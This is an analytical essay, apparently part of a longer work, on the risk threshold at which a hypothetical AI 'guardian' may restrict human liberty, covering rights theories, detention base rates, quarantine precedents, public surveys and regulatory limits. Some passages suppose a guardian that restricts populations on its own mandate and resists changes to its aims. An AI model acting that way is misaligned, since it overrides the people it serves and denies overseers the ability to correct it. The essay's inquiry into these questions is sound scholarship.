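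One reply to Alexander is that the boundary is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, we can be sure that saving one life is too little to justify detaining an innocent person and saving a billion is enough, without knowing where in between detention becomes justified. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't tell a guardian what to do in the unclear cases. The people who write the mandate could pick a number within the unclear range, as legislators pick a voting age, and would have to defend it as a reasonable convention.

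Another reply is that a right is a very strong reason that other reasons can eventually outweigh. The threshold is then no more arbitrary than the point at which any two considerations balance. But this makes the theory look like the break-even formula with a very large weight on rights violations. The theory still differs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, because the extra weight applies only to violations the guardian itself commits. If the guardian had to prevent 1,000 wrongful detentions to justify one of its own, it would not be allowed to detain one innocent person to stop a dictator from wrongfully detaining 500.

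Threshold deontologists also have to say how the threshold applies when the harm is uncertain. They could multiply the number of lives at stake by the probability that they will be lost. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, the guardian could then detain someone who had a 0.1% chance of killing a million people, or a one-in-8-million chance of killing all 8 billion. If one person in a million is planning an attack that would kill everyone, then everybody exceeds the one-in-8-million limit until the guardian learns something reassuring about them, and the right not to be detained would have disappeared.

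Alternatively, they could limit the probability of doing wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney discusses the proposal that we may perform an act if its chance of violating a constraint is below some threshold. If detaining an innocent person violates a constraint but detaining a real plotter does not, a 5% limit means the guardian must be more than 95% sure of someone's guilt before detaining them. Tarsney notes that this approach also seems arbitrary, because nothing explains where the figure comes from.

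What a limit on the chance of doing wrong permits also depends on whether we apply it to each decision or to a group of decisions. If the guardian is 96% sure of the guilt of each of 100 unconnected suspects, a 5% limit allows it to detain any one of them. But there is a 98% chance that at least one of the hundred is innocent, so the same limit forbids a policy of detaining them all.

People who think that only results matter could still write a mandate that protects rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes consequentialists who judge rules by their results and then judge acts by the rules, partly so that their theory will not permit killing innocent people for the greater good. They might forbid a guardian to detain anyone without trial because they expect the power to do more harm than good over time, but they would lose that reason for the ban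 if their forecast changed.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists, such as Finneron-Burns in the debate about extinction, judge rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. T. M. Scanlon developed this view partly as an alternative to adding up benefits. On his account, we compare individual complaints one at a time and choose the rule that minimizes the strongest one. A million mild headaches cannot outweigh one death, because each person can complain only about their own headache.

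In the standard case, everyone faces both the danger and the restriction. At a 10% risk, someone who values restricted life at 0.95 gains 0.05 if the guardian restricts everyone, and someone who values it at 0.8 loses 0.1. The loss is larger than the gain, so the person who loses has the stronger complaint and the guardian should leave people free. The two complaints are equally strong at a risk of 12.5%, halfway between the two people's own thresholds of 5% and 20%. The answer would be the same if billions of people valued restricted life at 0.95 and only one valued it at 0.8. Scanlon would avoid giving a single eccentric this much influence by counting only reasons that people in a certain position generally have.

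Contractualists disagree about how to count small risks. Suppose an experiment would expose each of 8 billion people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, but stopping it would end a scientist's career. About 8,000 people will die if it goes ahead. On the "ex ante" view, which Frick has defended, we judge complaints before anyone knows who will die. Each person can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of death, a risk most of us accept for much less than saving a career, so the scientist may proceed. On the "ex post" view, we consider the complaints of the people who will actually die, which are far stronger than the scientist's, so the experiment must stop.

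The ex ante view seems to ignore deaths that we know will happen. The ex post view seems to forbid too much, including air travel, because a plane crash will almost certainly kill someone on the ground eventually, and no passenger would lose as much from the end of air travel as that person would lose by dying.

Suppose instead that the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people at once and otherwise harms nobody. On the ex ante view, nothing has changed, because each person's risk is the same. On the ex post view, it is now very unlikely that anybody will have a complaint. If we discount the complaint for that reason, the scientist is allowed to risk everyone's extinction but not to run the experiment that kills 8,000 scattered people. Most people would consider the extinction risk worse. If we instead add the risks together, each experiment causes 8,000 deaths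 on average, which is surely enough to rule it out, but contractualists set out to avoid adding up risks across people.

### A thousand innocent people per plotter

A guardian would often have to decide which individuals to restrict. Bostrom describes an extreme policy for a world where mass destruction has become easy. The authorities would jail anyone they judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicts that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if this would prevent another attack.

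These two figures are nearly the same. If every prisoner had exactly a 1% chance of being a plotter, there would be 99 innocent prisoners for each guilty one. In practice, some prisoners would have a much higher chance, so the ratio would be lower.

To see how accurate the guardian would have to be, suppose one person in a million is a plotter, which makes 8,000 plotters in a world of 8 billion people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that an even larger share of people would cause mass destruction and that nothing could deter them. Suppose also that a test catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter. Each flagged person would have only about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter, so under the 1% rule the guardian could not detain anybody on this evidence alone.

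The number of false alarms is so high because almost everyone is innocent. Catching the last 1% of plotters would hardly change the ratio, whereas fewer mistakes about innocent people would change it a great deal:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total number | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 50% |
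| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 91% |

Only the last row meets the standard of proof that Blackstone's ratio implies. Running a second, equally good test on everyone the first one flagged would raise the chance to about 50% if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. But if both used the same messages and purchases, they would probably flag many of the same innocent people.

Whether eight million wrongful detentions could be worthwhile depends on what the policy prevents. If each plotter would otherwise kill 100,000 people, the policy would save about 99 lives for every innocent person detained. Someone who only counts lives would approve, while a deontologist with a threshold of 1,000 lives would not. But if a single plotter could destroy civilisation, the 80 plotters the test missed would still be a threat. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 55% chance that at least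 one destroyed civilisation, despite the detention of eight million innocent people.

The policy could also create plotters. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. He warns that expanding surveillance and policing could radicalise people even when the authorities mean well. If one in a thousand wrongful detentions turned a friend or relative into a plotter, the guardian would create about 8,000 new plotters, as many as there were at the start.

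### Preventive detention and quarantine

Courts already allow governments to confine some people for what they might do. In 1987, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that lets judges hold people awaiting trial if clear and convincing evidence shows that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. That standard, which the Court also used in *Addington*, sets how strong the evidence must be, but not how probable a future crime must be. Even if a guardian had overwhelming evidence that someone had a 1% chance of attempting an attack, a judge would still have to decide whether 1% was too dangerous.

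American courts have also allowed states to confine some sex offenders after they finish their sentences, but only if a mental abnormality or similar condition makes it seriously difficult for them to control their behaviour. Nozick similarly thought that preventive restraint might be legitimate if people are like mechanisms already in motion, but not if the harm depends on a wrong decision they have not yet made. On his view, it might be legitimate to restrain a plotter who has released a virus, but a high probability that an angry biology student would decide to attack would not by itself justify locking the student up.

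Nozick added that anyone who did detain people preventively would have to compensate them. He imagined a fenced and guarded resort with hotels and recreational facilities, so good that other people would try to get in. He described it to show supporters of detention what they would have to pay for, not as a proposal. Detaining eight million people at $100,000 a year each would cost $800 billion a year, or $100 for every person on Earth. Nozick concluded that there is little, if any, room for legitimate preventive detention.

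Quarantine seems easier to justify, even though the people it confines have done nothing wrong. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Toronto health officials identified about 23,000 people who needed to quarantine because they had been in contact with patients. Only 225 residents met the definition of a case. That is about a hundred people for each case, similar to the ratio Bostrom expects the public to accept for plotters.

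An infected person can kill others without deciding to, so Nozick's distinction between decisions and mechanisms favours quarantine. He also called people who endanger others through no fault of their own "innocent threats" and thought different principles apply to them than to innocent bystanders. But most of the people quarantined in Toronto were not infected, so they were not innocent threats.

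The main difference may be how much each person loses. A SARS quarantine lasted ten days, after which a healthy person was known to be safe. A hundred such quarantines take less than three years of people's lives in total. A guardian that detained 1,000 innocent people per plotter for 40 years each would take 40,000 years, nearly 15,000 times as much. No similar waiting period could prove that someone will never become a plotter.

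Quarantine looks much more like preventive detention when the danger does not pass. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without feeling ill. The authorities tried a milder restriction in 1910, when they released her on her promise to stop cooking for others. She went back to cooking, more people fell ill, and they confined her again from 1915 until her death in 1938. In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Sweden had wrongly confined a man with HIV, partly because it had not shown that less severe measures would be inadequate. A mandate could likewise let the guardian detain someone only if no milder restriction would bring the danger low enough.

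### Everyone lightly or a few people heavily

Instead of detaining suspects, a guardian could watch everyone. Suppose universal surveillance makes each life 5% worse, as in the standard case, while detention makes an innocent prisoner's life 80% worse. Watching 8 billion people would then take away the value of 400 million whole lives, while detaining 8 million innocent people would take away the value of 6.4 million, less than a sixtieth as much. Someone who adds up losses should therefore prefer detention if it works equally well, but someone who compares complaints one at a time should prefer surveillance, because no one it affects loses nearly as much as a prisoner.

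The threshold for detention depends on whether we consider people's complaints before or after the test. We assume, generously, that detention would remove all the risk. Before the test, each person has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful detention that would cost them 0.8, an average loss of 0.0008. Everyone should therefore accept the policy if the risk of catastrophe, p, is above 0.08%. After the test, an innocent person it flags loses 0.8 − p if detained, and everyone else loses p if the guardian does nothing. These complaints are equally strong when p is 40%, so the threshold for the same policy is 500 times as high as it was before the test.

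The argument for judging the policy before anyone is tested is that everyone takes the same gamble and gains from it. This is true only if the test is equally likely to flag anyone. A real test would flag biologists, political extremists and people who buy unusual equipment far more often than accountants. The accountants could then vote for a policy whose false alarms would almost never affect them. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament let the British government indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport, without trial, but not British ones. In 2004, the country's highest court ruled that the policy was disproportionate and discriminatory.

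Restricting everyone gives voters a reason to care how harsh the restriction is. It also fits Mill's view that each person should bear an equitable share of the sacrifices needed to defend society. But equal treatment can restrict people needlessly. Confining a whole city because one resident has typhoid would be no fairer to that resident and much worse for everyone else. Equal rules can also affect people differently. Constant surveillance might hardly bother someone with conventional habits but could ruin a dissident's life.

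A guardian could also restrict a few people lightly. Bostrom suggests that people under weak suspicion might lose access to the equipment and materials an attack requires, instead of going to prison. He also suggests that only people on a list of special concern might have to wear surveillance devices. If losing access made an innocent person's life 1% worse, the threshold after the test would fall from 40% to 0.5%, provided the measure removed all the risk. Restricting access might do so if the weapon required a DNA synthesiser, but not if anyone could build it from glass, metal and a battery.

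## How far apart are the thresholds that people and institutions use?

Different values can give the same guardian very different thresholds. The table applies six sets of values to the standard case, where a restriction lasts one century and removes all the risk. It shows what each set requires if the chance of catastrophe is 2%.

| Values | Threshold | At a 2% risk | Worked out under |
|---|---|---|---|
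| Total view, with 1,000 later centuries at stake | 0.005% | Restrict | How bad would extinction be? |
| Risk aversion proper, with probabilities squared | 2.5% | Leave people free | How much does attitude to risk change the threshold? |
| Ordinary expected value, one century | 5% | Leave people free | Why can't the facts alone set the threshold? |
| The same, with a 2% chance of a tyranny worse than extinction | 8.9% | Leave people free | How bad would the loss of freedom be? |
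| Maximin | Any risk above zero, or never | Restrict, unless the guardian might cause something worse than extinction | Do precautionary principles avoid the choice of a number? |
| Absolute rights | No number | Never restrict innocent people | Do individual rights rule out trading liberty for lower risk? |

At an estimated risk of 2%, the total view requires a restriction that ordinary expected value forbids. The guardian can't satisfy both, because it must either close the laboratories or leave them open, and its choice binds everyone. Two thresholds for the same restriction conflict in practice when the estimated risk lies between them. At 0.001%, the guardian would leave people free under all four views that use a percentage, and at 20% it would restrict them under all four.

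People with very different values could therefore support the same restriction if they put the risk at 25%, the median estimate from the 2026 summit on existential risk, and believed the restriction would work perfectly. If they put the risk at one in a million, they could all oppose it. Better estimates would not bring people who follow maximin or believe in absolute rights into these agreements, because neither view depends on the size of the risk.

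If the guardian had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worse than extinction, the total view's threshold would rise to about 4%, so even that view would leave people free at a 2% risk.

### Trading rights for health in the pandemic

Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, so researchers have to ask them what they would accept. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) analysed about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries during the first year of COVID-19 for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during such a crisis to maintain society's health and wellbeing, and those who answered 6 or more counted as willing. Early in the pandemic, about 61% of Americans were willing, compared with over 80% of Chinese respondents and 42% of Japanese respondents.

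A smaller survey, of 13,352 people in seven countries, came closer to measuring a threshold. Respondents were asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19 a policy would have to save before they supported it. Those who had received no extra information answered, on average, 49 for letting the government track the phones of people who tested positive and 55 for letting it track everyone's.

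These answers measure how well a restriction must work, not how likely the danger must be. Someone who expected COVID-19 to kill 1% of the population, and would accept universal tracking only if it saved 55 of every 100 victims, treated tracking as about as bad as the deaths of 0.55% of the population. Someone who gave the same answer but expected 0.1% to die treated it as only a tenth as bad. Alsan and colleagues later compared this question with a version that told people how many deaths to assume. Answers to the two versions were strongly correlated (0.76), so different expectations about the death toll probably explain only part of the variation.

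Worry made people more willing to give up rights. Alsan and colleagues showed material about exponential growth and overwhelmed hospitals to half of the respondents outside China. The added worry lowered the number of lives a policy had to save for respondents to accept it, by about 11 for tracking the sick and 14 for tracking everyone. In the researchers' model, each person has a threshold for each liberty and gives the liberty up when the perceived health risk exceeds it. The material might have raised the perceived risk, lowered the threshold or done both, and the researchers didn't try to separate these effects. We therefore can't tell from the survey what risk would make the same people accept tracking in another crisis.

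Thresholds seem to differ between groups. People in the poorest quarter were 14 percentage points less willing to sacrifice their rights than people in the richest quarter, and similar gaps remained after Alsan and colleagues adjusted for how worried people were about health. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although the disease had hit their communities harder. South Koreans who had come from the North, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans. A guardian that copied a national average would ignore these differences. It would overrule some people who know from experience how states can misuse the power to restrict rights.

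### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then judged whether the first 80% of deaths or the last 20% made the bigger difference. Some groups read a modified version of the scenario. The table shows the share who thought the last step, to extinction, was the bigger one:

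| Version of the scenario | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future if some people survive | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Most people who read the basic version therefore thought extinction was less than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity. If such a person would restrict everyone's liberty at a 5% risk of extinction, their threshold for imposing the same restriction to prevent the smaller catastrophe should be below 10%. On the total view, the two thresholds could be more than a hundred times apart.

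The reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who thought the last step was worse. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. If so, the answers after the reminder may reflect people's values better. But a reminder about the friends and relatives who would die might have moved the answers the other way, and the survey can't show which considerations people should have in mind. People who work on reducing existential risk consistently thought the last step was worse. If they wrote a guardian's mandate, they would probably choose a lower threshold for extinction than the public would without prompting.

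Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 Chinese participants. Their median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%.

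A top priority is different from a reason to restrict liberty. A government could spend more on preventing extinction than on anything else without putting anyone under surveillance, or ban one dangerous experiment while health care remained its top priority. Still, these answers are thousands of times higher than the total view's threshold of 0.005%.

They also change easily. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when asked to divide resources between preventing extinction and other goals, such as education.

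In another experiment, participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. The lesson had no clear effect on the probability they required, which stayed at about 20%. But it lowered their median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%, although it was meant only to teach them how to use probabilities.

At least a third of the first American sample must have given contradictory answers, because 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, while 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that position. A different group ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues on average, between law and order and transport.

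Many people probably have no settled threshold and invent a number when a researcher asks for one. Surveys can still show which considerations influence people, such as concern for the immediate victims or hope for a good future, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular threshold.

### Polls about AI

Recent polls about AI mostly ask how worried people are and which policies they support. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The 30% who chose "never" have a threshold of zero if extinction is their only reason, but they may have other objections to the technology. For the others in the 64%, the threshold depends on what they mean by "safe", since someone who would accept a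 0.1% risk of extinction and someone who would accept 5% could both give this answer.

Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, shortly after warnings from Anthropic employees made headlines. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. One question came close to asking about acceptable risk. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept risk to stay ahead. But respondents had to imagine how large the risk was and how far behind the country would fall.

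AI safety measures can have much broader support than stopping AI development. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

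People can believe that extinction is likely without treating it as urgent. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Voters who thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI might have very high thresholds, but they might also doubt that politicians can do anything, or say "likely" without really believing it.

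### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

People's behavior might be a better guide to the risks they accept than their answers to a pollster. The engineer Chauncey Starr took this approach in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies by trial and error, so that he could infer from accident statistics how much risk people accept. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with the monetary value of the benefits.

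Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. A disease that escapes from a laboratory is an involuntary risk for almost everyone, so Starr's rule would support a strict limit on the laboratory. But a guardian's surveillance would be involuntary too, and death statistics don't measure how much liberty people would give up for a longer life.

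The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues criticised this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) because it assumes that past behaviour reflects what people want now and treats the existing balance of risks and benefits as acceptable. People may also have tolerated a danger because they didn't know about it or had no alternative.

Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought the existing risks were too high, and their ratings of risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit. They would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. They therefore agreed with Starr that benefits can justify risks, but disagreed that society had already found the right balance. The group was too small and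 unusual to represent the public, but its answers show that people can live with risks they don't find acceptable.

The criticism is particularly strong for extinction risks. Billions of people have lived with the risk of nuclear war, but hardly any of them could have refused it. Trial and error can't find an acceptable risk of extinction either, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake.

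Familiarity also affects behaviour. The risk analyst James Hammitt told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones. They drive more often than they fly, so they think planes are more dangerous than cars, although planes are safer. A guardian that inferred its threshold from behaviour might tolerate a familiar danger and restrict people over a new one that was no more likely to kill them.

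### The limits regulators use

Regulators have to choose numbers even when the public disagrees. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained its choices in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a general framework that includes the British limits for nuclear safety. Workers may face a risk of up to one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for members of the public. If a risk is below these limits but not yet broadly acceptable, companies must keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would grossly outweigh the benefit.

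The public limit of one in 10,000 a year is about 1% per century. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. A guardian that used the public limit would therefore treat the 2% risk in the standard case as intolerable, while a guardian that maximised expected value would leave people free.

Under the same agency's separate guideline for large accidents, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. At that probability, an accident that kills exactly 50 people causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A danger that could kill 8 billion people would cause the same average if its probability were about one in 8 billion per century.

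When we extend these two limits to extinction, one is about 80 million times stricter than the other, because the individual limit ignores how many people would die together. The agency designed neither limit for extinction, and both normally lead to changes at a factory or power station, not to restrictions on a whole population. Before adopting an existing safety standard, a guardian's designers would have to decide which of its features should carry over.

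### A physics experiment and 120 expected deaths

Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. They feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn all the matter it met into more of its own kind. Two groups of physicists gave strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. They also used astronomy to put an upper limit on the risk, because if such collisions were dangerous, cosmic rays should already have caused similar disasters in space. One group based its limit on the survival of the Moon and the other on how rarely stars explode.

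The group that studied exploding stars put the chance of a rapid catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this bound "safe and stringent". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplies that bound by the world's population of 6 billion to get 120 expected deaths. Kent thought no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that, by the standard principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number.

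The group that studied the Moon originally wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but dropped the claim after Kent criticised it. Its weakest revised bound, one in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. The other group had claimed that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk equalled that group's bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

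These were upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. But he thought that people whose only reassurance is an upper limit should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. That objection seems weak, because ignoring the number of people at risk means treating a danger to one person like an equally probable danger to everyone.

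Kent compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to reduce the risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. He calculated that applying this rule consistently to the death of everyone would require a yearly risk far below one in 10¹⁵. If humanity could survive for another billion years, counting future lives would lower the limit to one in 10²².

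One objection is that these calculations leave out the benefits of physics. Kent partly accepted this, because an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But he replied that people would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people for certain, whatever its likely benefits. He also acknowledged that the value of future lives is controversial.

Leaders have accepted much larger risks when they thought more was at stake. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high. But the figure may still indicate how much risk Compton would have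 accepted to get the bomb during a world war.

Thresholds this far apart don't necessarily reflect different values. Kent guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten certain deaths for the sake of the collider. In a population of 6 billion, that gives a threshold of one in 600 million. In the standard case, the restriction is as bad as losing 400 million whole lives, and the threshold is 5%. The same person could consistently hold both thresholds, because cancelling an experiment harms humanity far less than restricting everyone's liberty.

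Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in it take part. A guardian's mandate could set limits for dangerous research in the same way, but it would still need a separate limit for each kind of restriction.

### Rules and risk attitudes of current AI systems

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude includes probabilities for a related problem. Claude usually can't check who is asking for help, so the constitution tells it to imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same request. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one in a thousand users, or one in a million, could use its help to harm others. These figures are illustrations, and Claude has to judge which, if either, fits a particular request. Refusing help still leaves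 people free to look for it elsewhere, so these figures could reasonably be much lower than a guardian's threshold for closing a laboratory.

The constitution also forbids Claude absolutely from some actions, such as helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These rules apply when Claude knows it would be breaking one or thinks this "quite likely", which the constitution doesn't define numerically. Like Nozick's side constraints, they limit what Claude itself may do and don't instruct it to stop other people's attacks. The constitution sets no probability of catastrophe at which Claude may restrict people's liberty.

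In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Harm minimisation and human agency are now two of its five main values, and models are supposed to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Listing both values doesn't determine how much agency people should give up for a given reduction in harm. A guardian with similar rules would most likely learn how to make that trade-off from the examples and feedback in its training.

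Training can also change a model's attitude to risk. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) tested 30 language models on economic choices and found that some avoided risk while others sought it. Training the models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious, sometimes so cautious that they recommended investing far too little. The models were from 2024 and the choices were about money, so current models might weigh liberty against extinction differently. But if similar training turned a risk-neutral guardian into one that squares probabilities, its threshold in the standard case would fall from 5% to 2.5%, even if nobody intended to lower it.

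## Can one threshold be fair to people who disagree about values?

Any threshold a guardian uses will suit some people's values better than others'. The people who write the mandate might look for a neutral rule, or for a fair procedure that combines everyone's views.

### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Many liberal philosophers think a state should be neutral, meaning its rules should not rest on one contested view of what is good. But a rule with a neutral justification can still favor some people over others. Suppose a government closes all shops on Sundays so that workers share a day off. It doesn't have to assume that any religion is true, but the law still suits Christians better than Jews or Muslims.

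The philosopher Charles Larmore argued in 1987 that liberal neutrality is about justification. When people disagree, he thought, they should try to settle the question from beliefs they share. John Rawls later agreed that nobody could achieve neutrality of effect in practice. A guardian couldn't either, because closing private laboratories would restrict biologists more than accountants, whatever the reason.

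Defenders of a guardian have a better chance of justifying the guardian neutrally than of justifying a particular threshold. Almost everyone wants to survive, so the defenders can argue for a guardian without assuming the total view or any religion. Rawls listed the orderly reproduction of society over time among the values that citizens may appeal to in politics. But people who agree that survival is worth a great deal can still disagree about how much liberty to give up for it. To justify a threshold of 5% rather than 20%, the designers would have to say that a restricted century is worth 0.95 of an unrestricted one rather than 0.8, and people have no shared belief that settles this.

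Jonathan Quong, a more recent defender of Rawls's approach, thinks a liberal state may take sides when people share basic values but weigh them differently, because the losers can still recognise the winners' reasons. The dispute between 5% and 20% seems to be of this kind, since both people care about survival and liberty, but the dispute about whether people who never exist lose anything may not be. If the designers therefore exclude the total view's threshold of 0.005%, the remaining percentages from the last section range from 2.5% to 8.9%, and the guardian would leave people free at a 2% risk. People who hold the total view would be unlikely to consider this exclusion neutral, because it would decide the case.

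### Rules that seem to take no side

Requiring the guardian to keep the risk of catastrophe at zero, instead of below some chosen number, would not avoid the problem. People would have to give up their liberty over a risk of one in a trillion, as under maximin, and the guardian would still break the rule because its own presence creates some risk.

The opposite rule would forbid any restriction without unanimous consent. Among 8 billion people, somebody would always refuse, including anyone planning an attack, so the guardian could never act. The rule also settles the dispute in advance by assuming that restrictions need consent and risks do not. People who live near a laboratory could just as reasonably demand that nobody put them at risk of a deadly disease without their consent, and that rule would settle the dispute the other way by closing every laboratory.

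Bostrom mentions a standard between these extremes. He describes states as not yet able to reliably prevent certain acts, particularly those that more than 99% of the population very strongly disfavours. This standard might make a useful limit on a guardian, although Bostrom uses it only to define a gap in policing. It would surely let the guardian stop someone from releasing a plague, while protecting most unpopular beliefs and ways of life. But 1% of the world's population is 80 million people, so the guardian could still suppress a harmless practice that only 10 million people defended.

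More seriously, this limit covers only the act the guardian wants to prevent. Nearly everyone condemns bioterrorism, but many would refuse to wear a camera around their neck to stop it. Hardly anyone condemns running a private laboratory, but people disagree about whether a 2% chance of a plague justifies closing one. They would still need a threshold to decide that.

Another approach is to stay neutral by letting people decide for themselves. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) discusses this option, which some writers recommend for self-driving cars, whose owners could choose the ethical settings. It would suit a guardian that enforced rules about motorcycle helmets. But an engineered disease crosses borders, so a country that chose a threshold of 8.9% would impose its choice on neighbours that preferred 0.005%. Bostrom says that if a single misuse of biotechnology could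 kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued freedom "too highly" would be a delinquent member of the international community. Its neighbours would have grounds for complaint, but "too highly" is a judgment about how much freedom to give up for safety, and the state would reject that judgment.

### States already set contested limits

Defenders of a guardian could reply that no state meets this standard either. Britain's official limit on the public's yearly risk of death is one in 10,000. Many British people would presumably choose a different figure, but few think the limit is illegitimate for that reason. Rawls thought that when citizens have argued from shared political values and still disagree, they may vote, and the result can be legitimate even if it is mistaken. A guardian's threshold might likewise need approval by a proper vote rather than a proof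 that is neutral between values.

The usual answer is that voters can remove a government. People who lose this year can hope to win in five years, when everyone will know more about how the limit works. They can have the same hope under a guardian that resists changes to its aims only if its mandate includes a realistic way to change the threshold.

This answer is persuasive about thresholds that are too low, but less so about thresholds that are too high. People can later vote to raise a threshold that restricts them needlessly, but they may not get another vote if the guardian leaves them free and catastrophe follows. States also make such decisions without everyone's consent. When a country decides to keep nuclear weapons, it exposes foreigners and future generations to a risk of war, though neither group can vote that country's government out.

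### Averaging the thresholds

The simplest procedure is to average people's thresholds. Suppose four equally large groups want thresholds of 0.005%, 2.5%, 5% and 8.9%. The result depends heavily on the kind of average:

| Method | Threshold | At a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.1% | Leave people free |
| Median | 3.75% | Leave people free |
| Geometric mean | 0.86% | Restrict |
| Mean of how bad catastrophe is, relative to the restriction | 0.02% | Restrict |

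Very low thresholds hardly affect the ordinary mean. If the first group cut its threshold from 0.005% to one in a billion, the mean would still be 4.1%. The geometric mean multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, so a group that lowers its threshold tenfold cancels out one that raises its threshold tenfold. The last method starts from the values behind the thresholds. A threshold of 5% implies that catastrophe is 20 times as bad as the restriction, and a threshold of 0.005% implies that it is 20,000 times as bad. The four ratios average about 5,000, almost entirely because of one group.

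None of these methods obviously favours anyone until we see the results. But at a 2% risk, the people who choose which average to use decide whether the guardian acts, and they could work out in advance which method suits them.

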